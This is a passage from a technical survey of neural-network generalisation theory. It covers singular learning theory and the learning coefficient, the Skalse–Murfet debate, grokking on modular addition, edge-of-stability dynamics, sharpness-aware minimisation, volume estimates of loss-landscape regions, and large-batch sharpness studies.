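Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and picking one at random does no better than guessing on the test inputs. On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer test errors than those with σ_w = 8, but both did badly on very complex targets. Fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs also generalised worse as σ_w rose.

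The comparison is informative because both values of σ_w use the same architecture and parameter-function map. The learning coefficient at any given setting of the weights is also the same, since it does not depend on the prior as long as the prior is positive there. In the free-energy formula, σ_w affects only the bounded term, which becomes unimportant as n goes to infinity but made the difference between good and poor generalisation with 64 examples. Larger initial weights also change how training proceeds, but a calculation based only on the random draws and the data reproduced the main pattern.

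What counts as simple still depends on the architecture. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, analyses a network with discrete weights that corresponds exactly to formulas in *disjunctive normal form*. These are lists of conditions joined by "or", where each condition joins input bits or their negations by "and". Random weights are exponentially more likely to produce functions with short formulas, and penalising large weights during training strengthens this bias. Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of bits are 1, takes one sentence to define, but its shortest formula of this type has 64 conditions for seven bits. Mingard treats it as a special case that generalises badly.

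### Skalse's polynomial

In 2023 Joar Skalse argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. Its theorems cover any model that meets their assumptions, including models that favour complicated functions. How a Bayesian learner generalises from limited data depends on its prior and its parameter-function map, and Skalse objected that the theory abstracts away from both.

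Skalse illustrated this with a polynomial that has 15 parameters. In the version that Daniel Murfet discusses in the first reply, the coefficient of xᵏ is a product of k + 1 separate parameters:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

The only training example is x = 1, y = 1. Both the constant function 1 and x⁴ fit it. Skalse claimed that x⁴ has the smaller learning coefficient because more parameters can change without affecting that function, so learning would favor the more complicated function.

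The calculation doesn't support this. With that single example, λ is ½ at every exact fit, because changing θ₁ always changes the prediction at rate 1. To compare the functions themselves, suppose the inputs are spread out enough to determine all five coefficients. The divergence then behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients, and since no two coefficients share a parameter, their learning coefficients add up:

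- A coefficient whose true value is not zero contributes ½, with multiplicity 1.
- A coefficient whose true value is zero also contributes ½. If it is a product of j parameters, its multiplicity is j, as in the case a²b², where j = 2.

Both functions therefore have λ = 5/2. The combined multiplicity is 1 plus the sum of each multiplicity's excess over 1, which gives m = 11 for the constant and m = 7 for x⁴. The difference affects only the log log n term of the free energy, where it slightly favours the constant. After another commenter objected, Skalse reversed the order of the parameters, which swaps the multiplicities but leaves λ at 5/2 for both functions.

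A different model does make Skalse's point:

f(x) = u x⁴ + (1 − u)(v₁x + v₂x² + v₃x³)

The model computes the zero function only when all four parameters are zero. It is regular there, so λ = 4/2 = 2. It computes x⁴ whenever u = 1, because the factor 1 − u then removes v₁, v₂ and v₃ from the function. Only moving u away from 1 changes the function, so λ = ½. By the formula λ/n, a Bayesian learner with 1,000 examples has an expected error of 0.002 nats if the truth is zero and 0.0005 nats if the truth is x⁴. The learner needs four times as much data to reach the same expected error when the truth is zero.

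This model also gives a bad result when several functions fit the same data. Suppose all the measurements are at x = 1 and their true mean is 1. The expected extra loss is then ½(1 − u)²(1 − v₁ − v₂ − v₃)², which is zero if u = 1 or if the three v's sum to 1. The straight line f(x) = x is one of the exact fits, with u = 0 and v₁ = 1. The two solution surfaces cross where both conditions hold, and the multiplicity there rises from 1 to 2. Every point on the crossing has u = 1 and so computes x⁴. As measurements accumulate, the posterior slowly concentrates near the crossing, and the prediction at x = 2 approaches 16 instead of the straight line's value of 2.

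### What Murfet conceded, and what remains

Murfet accepted that the learning coefficient λ and Kolmogorov complexity measure different things. The learning coefficient measures how much information is needed to refine an almost correct parameter within a given model, and one can build a model in which little is needed near a complicated function. Murfet then separated the question of how a model with surplus parameters can generalise at all, when criteria such as BIC penalise every parameter, from the question of why neural networks in particular generalise on real data.

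On the possibility of generalisation, Murfet thinks the theory comes close to an answer. It still has to show that limits of infinite data are relevant in practice, that Bayesian error resembles the error of a trained network, and that the variance condition holds. An explanation of why neural networks generalise would need some fact specific to them, and the known results fall far short of that. The theory does narrow the problem. If one draws a single network from the posterior, its expected loss is about

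L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the lowest loss the model can reach and ν is the singular fluctuation. The question then becomes why neural networks have low values of L₀, λ and ν on natural data.

Skalse agreed that this was a real reduction of the problem, but considered the parameter-function map more promising. Skalse called the polynomial pathological and thought it almost certain that small λ goes with simplicity in neural networks. Neither Skalse nor Murfet identified a technical claim on which they disagreed. Murfet granted that some popular accounts had led readers to think the theory had settled why neural networks generalise.

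Other commenters proposed reasons why neural networks might differ from the polynomial. One considered a ReLU network with a single input, which computes a piecewise linear function. Each neuron adds a term s·ReLU(x − t), which changes the slope by s at position t. If s is not zero, the data determine both s and t, and the neuron adds 1 to λ. If s is zero, t can vary without changing the function, and at a typical value of t the neuron adds only ½. A function with fewer bends therefore has a shorter description and a smaller λ. Kurumadani's bounds for surplus tanh neurons fit the same pattern.

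Another commenter generalised this to data produced by a network narrower than the one being trained. The wider network then has more neurons than it needs, so its λ is smaller than if fitting the data required its full width. Skalse replied that this explains good generalisation only if small networks describe the world well.

A third comment applied to Skalse's own explanation as well. One can describe any function f by first describing the architecture and then picking out the region of parameter space that computes f. If the region has probability P(f), the second part takes about −log₂ P(f) bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of f cannot exceed this total by more than a constant, so

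P(f) ≤ 2^(−complexity of f + constant)

Any architecture with a short description, including ordinary polynomials, must therefore give low probability to complex functions, yet polynomials often generalise badly. The bound sets no minimum probability, so an architecture can also give tiny probabilities to many simple functions, as Mingard's discrete network does to parity. An explanation of why neural networks work well has to show that they give tiny probabilities to fewer of the simple functions that matter in practice. The commenter thought that neither singular learning theory nor Skalse's account had shown this.

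### Grokking as a change of region

*Grokking* is generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. The standard task is modular addition. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must give the remainder when a + b is divided by p. It soon gets every training sum right but fails on the others, and much later its test accuracy rises abruptly. Since the early and late solutions both fit the training data, researchers can directly compare their learning coefficients.

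*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* interprets grokking as a move from a memorising region with larger λ to a generalising region with smaller λ. Its main experiment used p = 53 and networks with 1,024 hidden neurons that square their inputs, with results averaged over 100 random seeds. The λ estimated from training data alone peaked after the networks had fitted that data, then fell as test accuracy climbed. Panickssery and Vaintrob had reported similar results in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (2023).

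Taken at face value, the paper's exact formulas predict that λ rises when the network generalises, rather than falling as observed. For a memorising network whose first layer stays at its random initial values, they give a λ between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK, where K is the number of hidden neurons. In this experiment, that range is about 2,800 to 27,100. For a typical solution that has learned useful features, they give ½K(3p − 1), or about 80,900.

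The two formulas are not directly comparable, because the memorising case counts only changes to the second layer. The larger value also assumes that all 1,024 neurons are distinct. If the trained network effectively used fewer than 344 distinct neurons, the same formula would give a value below 27,100. The evidence for a fall therefore comes from the measured curve, and such estimates depend heavily on the sampler's settings.

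The final estimate of λ grew in proportion to the network's width, although networks of every width learned to add. The correct answers have the same short description at every width, so λ cannot be a measure of the function alone and can at most rank solutions within one architecture. After test accuracy levelled off, the estimated λ kept falling, which suggests that the solution was still becoming simpler, even though the Hessian trace began to rise because the solution was becoming sharper.

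### Does the smallest λ give a readable mechanism?

Modular addition is useful for another reason, which is that researchers know how trained networks do it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarises the mechanism. The first layer represents a and b as waves with a few frequencies k, and hidden neurons combine them into waves that depend on a + b. The score for a candidate answer c is then a sum of terms

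cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

each of which is largest when c is the right answer.

A neuron can combine the waves by squaring their sum. Let α = 2πka/p and β = 2πkb/p. The square of cos α + cos β contains the cross term 2 cos α cos β, which equals cos(α + β) + cos(α − β). A second neuron that uses sines instead has the cross term 2 sin α sin β, which equals cos(α − β) − cos(α + β). Subtracting the second cross term from the first leaves 2 cos(α + β), which depends only on the sum a + b. Further neurons can cancel the remaining terms.

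Levine asks whether degeneracy forces this structure in a network of at least 2p − 1 squaring neurons, trained on all p² sums for an odd p. Some of the network's exact fits are readable, meaning that every neuron with any effect uses a single frequency. The question is whether, among all exact fits within a fixed ball that contains a readable one, those with the smallest local learning coefficient λ are always readable. The first interesting case is p = 5 with nine neurons, which has 135 weights. Levine listed the problem as open in September 2026. A proof would connect small λ to a mechanism that one can read from the weights, while a counterexample would show that the most degenerate solution can be unreadable.

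Even a proof would not show that networks learn waves because of their degeneracy. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) credits Morwani and colleagues with a different explanation. They showed that training selects the solutions with the largest *margin*, the lead of the correct answer's score over its rivals, and that on algebraic tasks these solutions use waves. The learning rule also matters. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks trained on addition with p = 31 relied on more frequencies when the researchers changed how training distributes credit among neurons. The learning coefficient λ of an exact fit does not depend on the rule that found it, so λ alone cannot explain the difference.

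*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that one ReLU neuron trained on every sum without weight decay need not settle on a single frequency. This result concerns how training proceeds in a different network, so it does not answer Levine's question about the most degenerate fits.

### A degenerate shortcut

A network can learn a simple, readable mechanism that its designers did not want. Levine points out that the theory does not guarantee that the selected solution implements the intended behaviour. The solution may be a shortcut that gives the same answers as the intended behaviour on the training distribution but fails elsewhere.

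Wang and Murfet studied a task with one such shortcut. They trained transformers to decide whether a string of brackets is properly nested, as (()) is and ))(( is not. The training data left out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is badly nested. On the remaining strings, counting the brackets gives the same answers as checking the nesting, so both rules reach perfect training accuracy. On the omitted strings, a network that counts gets almost all the answers wrong, while one that checks nesting gets almost all of them right.

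Wang and Murfet measured which training strings most affected the estimated λ of each solution, then added two kinds of strings to the training data. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two extra opening brackets or two extra closing brackets, and their closing brackets tend to outnumber their opening ones when read from left to right. Both rules reject all the added strings. Wang and Murfet trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

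| Training data | Effect on estimated λ | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None (baseline) | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | Rises for nesting, hardly changes for counting | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | Falls for both, and more for nesting | 0.497 |

In both cases the networks shifted towards the rule whose λ had fallen relative to the other's, as the theory predicts for Bayesian learning. This gives the theory only limited support, because the almost-equal strings were meant to raise λ for counting but lowered it for both rules. Adding strings also changes the training gradients, so something other than λ could have caused the shift. For example, almost-nested strings give the networks direct practice in comparing the numbers of brackets.

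Whatever the cause, all 100 networks trained with extra almost-nested strings learned to count. A held-out test drawn from their training distribution could not have shown this, because both rules give the same answer on every string in it.

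## Whether training favours flat or large regions

The geometry of the loss landscape can explain how trained networks behave only if training tends to end in flat or large regions. Curvature and volume could influence where training ends independently of each other. Gradient descent cannot settle in a region that is too steep for its step size, and a large region may be easier to reach from a random start.

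### How the step size limits curvature

At distance t from a minimum along an eigenvector with curvature κ, the gradient is κt. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes the distance to

t − ηκt = (1 − ηκ)t

The distance shrinks if ηκ lies between 0 and 2. If ηκ exceeds 2, each step jumps over the minimum and lands further away on the other side. Gradient descent can therefore settle at the minimum only if the largest curvature κ₁ satisfies ηκ₁ ≤ 2, unless it happens to land exactly there. Along a null direction, κ is zero, so the distance stays the same.

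In the model f(x) = abx with the single example x = 1, y = 2, the largest curvature at a solution is a² + b². A step size of 0.1 allows curvatures up to 20, so training can settle at (1, 2) or (4, ½) but not at (0.1, 20). At a step size of 0.4 the limit is 5, which is exactly the curvature at (1, 2). Above 0.5 no solution is stable, because the limit falls below 4, the curvature of the flattest solution.

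All these solutions compute 2x, so the step size here affects which weights training reaches but not which function they compute. It can select between functions only if they require different curvatures. In the earlier two-neuron network f(x) = u₁ReLU(x) + u₂ReLU(x − 1), trained on one example at x = 2, the largest curvature is 5 at every exact fit, so the step size cannot select between fits that predict 6 at x = 3 and fits that predict 7.

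### The edge of stability

Training that starts in a valley too steep for its step size need not diverge. In abx, let r = ab − 2 be the error. A step replaces a by a − ηrb and b by b − ηra, and squaring and subtracting gives

a² − b² ← (1 − η²r²)(a² − b²)

The imbalance a² − b² would stay constant if the steps were infinitely small, but with finite steps every error of moderate size shrinks it. On the hyperbola ab = 2, the curvature equals √((a² − b²)² + 16), so shrinking the imbalance makes the solution flatter.

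Suppose η = 0.15, so that training is stable only at curvatures up to 13.3, and training starts at a = 4, b = 0.51, where the curvature is about 16.3. The error is only 0.04 at first, but it changes sign at every step and grows by about 40% each time. After 13 steps it has reached 2.5 in size, and the loss has risen from 0.0008 to 3.1. The large errors reduce the imbalance from 15.7 to 8.8, after which the oscillation dies out and training settles near (3.04, 0.66), where the curvature is 9.7.

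Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that the same limit applies to real networks. *Flatland* (Galli, Fox and colleagues, 2026) summarises their results. With a fixed step size η, the loss at first falls steadily while the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rises. Once that eigenvalue reaches about 2/η, it stays near that value, and the loss fluctuates but continues to fall overall. This second phase is called the *edge of stability*.

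The initial rise can also occur in the model abx, where the largest eigenvalue grows from 1 at a = b = 1 to 4 at the solution a = b = √2. In 2022 Damian and colleagues explained why the rise stops at 2/η. Too much curvature makes the weights oscillate, and the oscillation reduces the curvature, as in the run above. They called this mechanism self-stabilisation. Galli and colleagues describe the argument as semi-formal.

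Exactly at the limit, the quadratic approximation predicts neither growth nor decay, so a rigorous analysis needs higher derivatives. *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold* (2026) computes the third and fourth derivatives for deep linear networks at their flattest minima, with the step size close to the limit.

### Label noise and sharpness-aware minimisation

Once the curvature is below the limit, the errors shrink to zero and the flattening stops. Random noise in the labels can keep the flattening going. If we add fresh noise of variance s² to the label for the model abx at every step, the error keeps fluctuating, with a mean square of about s² when η is small. By the formula above, the imbalance then shrinks by a fraction η²s² per step until a² = b², where the Hessian trace is smallest. With η = 0.01 and s = 1, about 10,000 steps reduce the trace from 16.25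 at (4, ½) to roughly 7.

The same calculation works for a larger network that fits its data exactly, trained with squared error and one example per step. To leading order in η, the noise makes the weights jitter around the valley floor with variance ηs²/2 in every curved direction. This raises the average loss by ηs²/4 times the Hessian trace. Gradient descent responds to the average, so the weights drift along the valley floor by

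−(η²s²/4) × gradient of the Hessian trace

per step. Some of the directions along the floor are null only on the training inputs, so the drift can change the function. In the earlier example, where a linear network has to fill in the fourth entry of a 2-by-2 matrix, the trace is lowest when the matrix has rank one. Label noise would therefore push training towards the rank-one answer, though slowly, because the rate depends on the square of the step size.

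*Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, pursues flatness deliberately. As Omae and colleagues describe it, the method looks for the nearby perturbation that raises the loss most and then reduces the loss at that point. In practice each step is

δ = ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖

w ← w − η∇L(w + δ)

The first line moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction of the gradient, which approximates the worst perturbation. The second line updates the original weights using the gradient at that new point. Each step takes two gradient evaluations instead of the one used in ordinary training.

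In abx, SAM shrinks the imbalance by a fraction of about 2ηρ² per step when η is small, even without noise. With η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the imbalance falls by a factor of e in about 5,000 steps. Omae and colleagues instead reduce curvature by lowering an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue, μ + √(N − 1)·σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all N eigenvalues. Their solutions were about as flat as SAM's, but their exact formula for the bound's gradient covers only binary classifiers with one hidden layer.

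### From stable training to test error

Stability could affect test error if it limited how sharply the network's output can change between training examples. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) makes this argument in the quotient space, where all rescaled copies of a network count as one point. Ma and Ying (2021) made a similar argument for ordinary weights, using a measure of flatness that changes under rescaling.

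Let gᵢ be the gradient of the network's output on example i, taken on the quotient. For squared error and an exact fit, the Hessian trace F is the average of ‖gᵢ‖². Near the fit, a step of SGD multiplies the displacement by I − ηA, where A is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over a batch of B examples. Miyagawa calls the fit stable if a step does not increase the expected squared length of any displacement. Adding up this condition over a set of perpendicular directions gives

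2E[trace A] ≥ ηE[trace A²]

The left side is 2F, and the expectation on the right is at least F²/B. It follows that

F ≤ 2B/η

Smaller batches and larger steps force flatter solutions. Stability limits only the largest curvature in full-batch gradient descent, but it limits the sum of all the curvatures when the batch size is one.

The first layer multiplies its weights by the input, so the derivatives with respect to the two are related. In abx, the derivative with respect to the first-layer weight a is bx and the derivative with respect to the input x is ab, so the second is a/x times the first. A network whose output is insensitive to its first-layer weights is therefore also insensitive to its inputs, as long as those weights are not too large and the inputs are not too small. In general, the average squared input gradient at the training examples is at most kF, where k depends on these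 sizes and on the choice of metric.

To reach test error, Miyagawa assumes that a share 1 − q of new inputs fall within a distance ε of some training input, without crowding around only a few of them. The true function must change at a rate of at most R, and the network must be linear within each of these small neighbourhoods. The network and the true function agree at each training input, so they cannot move far apart nearby. The expected squared error is then at most

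2νε²(kF + R²) + 4M²q

where ν measures crowding and M bounds the size of both functions.

Even when F = 0, the bound allows an error of 2νε²R². For images and other high-dimensional data, most new inputs are far from every training example, so ε cannot be small. Miyagawa acknowledges that the covering condition is restrictive for such data. In the experiment, small ReLU networks learned from 25 points in four dimensions. Every test input was chosen to lie within 0.15 of a training input, so the condition held by construction. All 28 runs that fitted the data satisfied the bound.

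The theorem also assumes that SGD takes its steps in the metric of the quotient. Ordinary SGD takes its steps in weight space, where equivalent weights can lead to different changes in the function, as they did in the first steps from a = b = 1 and a = 2, b = ½. So the bound on F does not yet cover ordinary SGD.

### When training becomes too flat too early

Larger steps lead to flatter regions, but the flattest regions may not fit the data at all. Galli and colleagues trained several image-classifier architectures on 5,000 images from each of four datasets, using step sizes close to the largest that still allow convergence. At each step, their method doubles or halves the step size until the loss just passes a test that permits some increases in the loss.

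With K classes and the mean squared error, the second derivative of the loss with respect to each output bias is exactly 2/K. No diagonal entry of the Hessian can exceed its largest eigenvalue, so the largest curvature is always at least 2/K. Some runs reached this lower bound within about 100 steps and then got stuck, with accuracy no better than guessing. In at least one layer, more than 95% of the neurons had outputs near zero, and almost no gradient reached the hidden layers. The Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so these were saddle points, not minima.

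Adding an output bias to the two-parameter model reproduces this. Let f(x) = abx + d, with loss ½(y − f(x))², inputs and labels that average zero, inputs of variance 1 and a true slope of 0.8. At a = b = d = 0, the gradient is zero and the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 (from the bias), 0.8 and −0.8. At the flattest solution that learns the slope, the largest curvature is 1.6, so the saddle point, where the model has learned nothing, is flatter than every solution. Galli and colleagues also saw pairs of eigenvalues that cancel, but left explaining them to future work.

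In successful runs, the curvature stayed slightly above 2/K. Runs that had failed succeeded when the step size η was kept below K, which keeps the stability limit 2/η above 2/K. These results show that low curvature is not a sign of success while the loss is still high. They do not contradict the flat minima hypothesis, which compares solutions that already fit the training data.

### Estimating the volume of a region

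Under the volume hypothesis, the size of a region matters more than the dynamics inside it. To measure that size, we can start at a trained solution, pick a random direction u and search for the distance r(u) at which the loss first exceeds a tolerance. In N dimensions, the volume is

(volume of the unit ball) × (average of r(u)ᴺ over random directions)

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019), by Huang and colleagues, applied this idea to "poisoned" networks, which were made to generalise badly by training them to fit the normal training data but give wrong answers on a separate set of examples. On photographs of house numbers, the regions around normal solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than those around poisoned ones. In a network with a million parameters, making a region only 2.3% wider in every direction increases its volume by that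 factor.

A null direction, such as a weight leading from a pixel that is always blank, can make the volume infinite. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) therefore measure volume under the Gaussian distribution used to initialise the network, which makes it a probability. They note that the method measures only the part of a region that can be reached from the solution in a straight line without leaving the region. For the model abx with slope 2, the whole low-loss region has infinite area, but the part reachable in a straight line from (1, 2) has finite area because the valley curves away.

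The estimate is usually far too small as well, because rare directions with a very large r(u) dominate the average. For example, an ellipsoid with 1,000 axes, half of radius 1 and half of radius 10, has 10⁵⁰⁰ times the volume of the unit ball. A random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones typically limit r(u) to about 1.4, so a typical estimate is only 10¹⁴⁸. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the extra samples. They identify these directions from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already stores.

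For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability that random weights give nearly the same predictions as the trained model is one in 10^360,000,000. That is about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits of a standard floating-point number. Either the estimate is still far too low, or the initial distribution gives very little probability to weights as large as the trained ones.

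On CIFAR-10 photographs, a poisoned network with 3.4 million parameters ended training in a smaller region than a normal network did, in agreement with Huang and colleagues. But for much of training, the poisoned network's region was larger. The order switched at about 30,000 steps, which is also when the loss on ordinary held-out images and the loss on the separate poison set diverged strongly.

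Over a wide range of tolerances ε, the estimated volumes shrank roughly as ε^(N/2), the rate for a regular model, but this does not show that the networks were regular. If the loss is quadratic, r(u) is proportional to √ε in every direction that is not exactly null, and a random direction is almost never exactly null. Each sample therefore scales as ε^(N/2) even if most curvatures are zero, unless r(u) is so large that the Gaussian weighting cuts it off. So the method can compare two solutions at one tolerance, but it detects degeneracy poorly.

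Comparing the volumes of single regions also does not fully test whether volume explains generalisation. Fan and colleagues note that solutions that generalise well could each occupy a small region but still have a large total volume if there are enough of them.

### Guessing weights at random

We can test the effect of total volume by drawing weights at random until they fit the training data, a procedure known as *guess and check*. It finds each function that fits the data with a probability proportional to the volume of the settings that compute it. If training found functions with the same probabilities, it would generalise as well as guess and check.

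In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard and colleagues trained networks many times to zero training error and recorded how often SGD found each function. These frequencies correlated closely with the functions' Bayesian probabilities, which depend only on the initial distribution and the training data. Peleg and Hein object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) that the Bayesian probabilities relied on an approximation for infinitely wide networks.

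In 2023, Chiang and colleagues ran guess and check and reported that it generalised about as well as SGD at equal values of a normalised loss. Peleg and Hein traced this result to how SGD was initialised. Chiang and colleagues drew every initial weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes the scores very large. Once the network classifies the training images correctly, its loss is therefore almost zero, so the gradient nearly vanishes and SGD barely moves further.

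Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to tell the digit 0 from the digit 7 using 16 images. With the original starting weights, SGD reached a test accuracy of 83.6% and guess and check reached 82.8%. With the standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, but guess and check did not improve because rescaling a layer of these ReLU networks does not change their classifications. Wider networks generalised better under SGD but not under guess and check. Deeper networks generalised worse under both.

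Guess and check is practical only for tiny datasets, because a random guess at 32 binary labels is right about once in 4.3 billion tries. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reached 600 images in ten classes by counting weight settings instead of guessing. Its networks have binary weights, so volume is the number of weight settings. A random walk flips a few weights at a time, and its rules are adjusted to make it less likely to return to combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. Once it visits all combinations equally often, the number of settings that belong to each can be calculated from these adjustments. The table gives the results for the basic architecture, and the last column divides the error rate of typical random solutions by that of gradient descent.

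| Dataset | Training images | Random solutions, test accuracy | Gradient descent, test accuracy | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| MNIST digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| MNIST digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

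Pakman and colleagues emphasise that the gap in accuracy generally narrows as the data grow. They suggest that this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues, who used larger datasets and often found that typical low-loss networks matched or beat SGD. But the gap must narrow as both accuracies approach 100%. On the digits, the random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's relative advantage grew. The clothing images were the only ones on which both the accuracy gap and the error ratio shrank.

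Theory supports a limited version of the volume hypothesis. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D, with weights drawn uniformly from all settings that fit the data. If a smaller network of width w and depth d computes the true function, the chance of a wrong prediction on a new input is at most about

wdWD/n

up to constants and logarithms. The reason is the idle neurons described earlier. To embed the small network in the large one, the weights from surplus neurons into useful ones must be close to zero, but the surplus neurons' own incoming weights are almost free. There are about wW restricted weights per layer instead of W². With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about 10 million parameters.

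This bound still gets worse as W grows. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) prove that for matrix factorisation, guess and check generalises worse as width increases, and that it does worse than gradient descent there. They also prove that it improves with depth, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein observed in image classifiers. So how much gradient descent adds to the architecture's own bias depends on the architecture and the task.

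### What separates gradient descent from Bayesian sampling

Singular learning theory describes a learner that samples from the Bayesian posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would behave like such a sampler if its gradient noise had the same strength everywhere and in every direction. SGD with a constant step size eventually keeps moving around an optimum, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows how to tune it so that the distribution of the points it visits approximates the posterior.

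Ordinary training noise does not have the required form. Label noise makes the weights jitter equally in all curved directions, whereas the posterior's spread along an eigenvector with curvature κ is proportional to 1/√κ, so it is ten times narrower where the curvature is 100 times larger. Along the valley floor, label noise drives the weights towards the lowest trace, while the posterior stays as spread out as the prior and the valley's width allow.

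Scherlis and Belrose therefore consider it likely that SGD does not sample from the posterior in real networks. They favour a weaker hypothesis, in which the probability that SGD ends in a region is proportional to the region's volume, but the distribution within the region can differ from the posterior. Nobody has proved this either. The probability of ending in a region depends on how many starting points lead there, and many can lead to a small region at the bottom of a wide slope. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the volume of those starting points instead of the volume of the region.

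Levine proposes to begin with deep linear networks, where both sides are open to calculation. In abx with inputs of variance 1 and a target slope s, gradient descent with very small steps from a = b changes the slope c = ab at the rate

dc/dt = 2c(s − c)

A slope that starts at c = 0.001 gets halfway to a target of 2 at time 1.9, but halfway to a target of 1 only at time 3.5. Similarly, a deep linear network with suitable small starting weights learns the singular values of its target matrix separately, the largest first. The loss falls in steps, with long plateaus near saddle points where the network has learned only the k largest singular values. The order depends on the singular values and the starting weights, not on volume.

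Levine asks whether the learning coefficient λ, a Bayesian measure of complexity, rises in steps as the loss falls in steps. For a product of two 60-by-60 matrices, λ is 1,350 if the target matrix is zero and 1,800 if it has full rank, which suggests that it might. But those values belong to different targets, and for a fixed target λ is not defined at a saddle point. Some nearby parameter settings have a lower loss than the saddle, so the volume of settings whose loss exceeds the saddle's by less than a given tolerance does not shrink to zero as the tolerance does. Levine suggests using the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, and listed the problem as open in September 2026.

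The model abx shows that this candidate cannot give a rising staircase in general. With a target slope of 2, the loss near the origin is about 2 − 2ab, so the settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's satisfy roughly |ab| < ε/2. Their area shrinks as ε log(1/ε), which gives an exponent of 1. At the solutions the exponent is ½, so it falls as the network learns. In larger networks the exponent is at most 1 at every saddle, because the settings with exactly the saddle's loss include a surface of dimension N − 1, and the region around that surface is at least about ε thick. For a 60-by-60 target of full rank, the candidate would stay at or below 1 on every plateau and then jump to 1,800 at the end.

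## How well flatness predicts generalisation

Most studies of flatness and generalisation train many networks, measure the sharpness of each, and compute the correlation with test performance. A few instead make networks flatter or sharper and check whether test performance changes. Sharper networks usually do worse when the networks differ only in batch size, optimiser or the number of wrong labels, but the correlation often disappears or changes sign when they differ in data augmentation, architecture or the amount of training data.

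### Large batches and sharp minima

Large batches let many processors share the work of one SGD step, but networks trained this way often do worse on test data. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six classifiers with batches of 256 examples and with batches of 10% of the training data. They trained each classifier five times at each batch size, continuing each run until the loss stopped improving. Their sharpness measure is roughly the largest percentage rise in the loss when each weight w can change by up to 0.001(|w| + 1).

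| Data and network | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, fully connected | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| TIMIT speech, fully connected | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow convolutional | 80.04% | 77.26% | 29 | 707 |
| CIFAR-10, deep convolutional | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
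| CIFAR-100, shallow convolutional | 49.58% | 46.45% | 30 | 259 |
| CIFAR-100, deep convolutional | 63.08% | 57.81% | 13 | 422 |

Large batches lowered accuracy and raised sharpness in all six cases, but accuracy did not tend to fall more where sharpness rose more. On MNIST, sharpness rose 167-fold and accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, while in the shallow CIFAR-100 network, sharpness rose ninefold and accuracy fell by 3.1 points. Across the six cases, the rank correlation between the rise in sharpness and the loss of accuracy is −0.14.

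Keskar and colleagues suggested that the gradient noise of small batches pushes the weights out of sharp regions. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, proposed instead that large-batch networks generalise worse because their weights are updated fewer times. For the same number of passes through the data, a batch 16 times as large gives a sixteenth as many updates. They found that the distance between the weights and their starting point grew with the logarithm of the number of updates. Raising the learning rate and normalising activations over small sub-batches cut the accuracy gap from 5% to between 1% and 2%. Giving the large-batch network as many updates as the small-batch one removed the gap.

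Hoffer and colleagues found that further updates at a high learning rate improved final accuracy even after the validation error had levelled off. Training until the loss stops improving, as Keskar and colleagues did, is therefore not enough for a fair comparison of small and large batches. Hoffer and colleagues' result shows that large batches need not generalise badly, but it does not rule out a role for flatness. In an informal argument, they themselves assume that wide minima generalise better and that the weights need many updates to travel far enough to reach one.

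### Comparing thousands of networks

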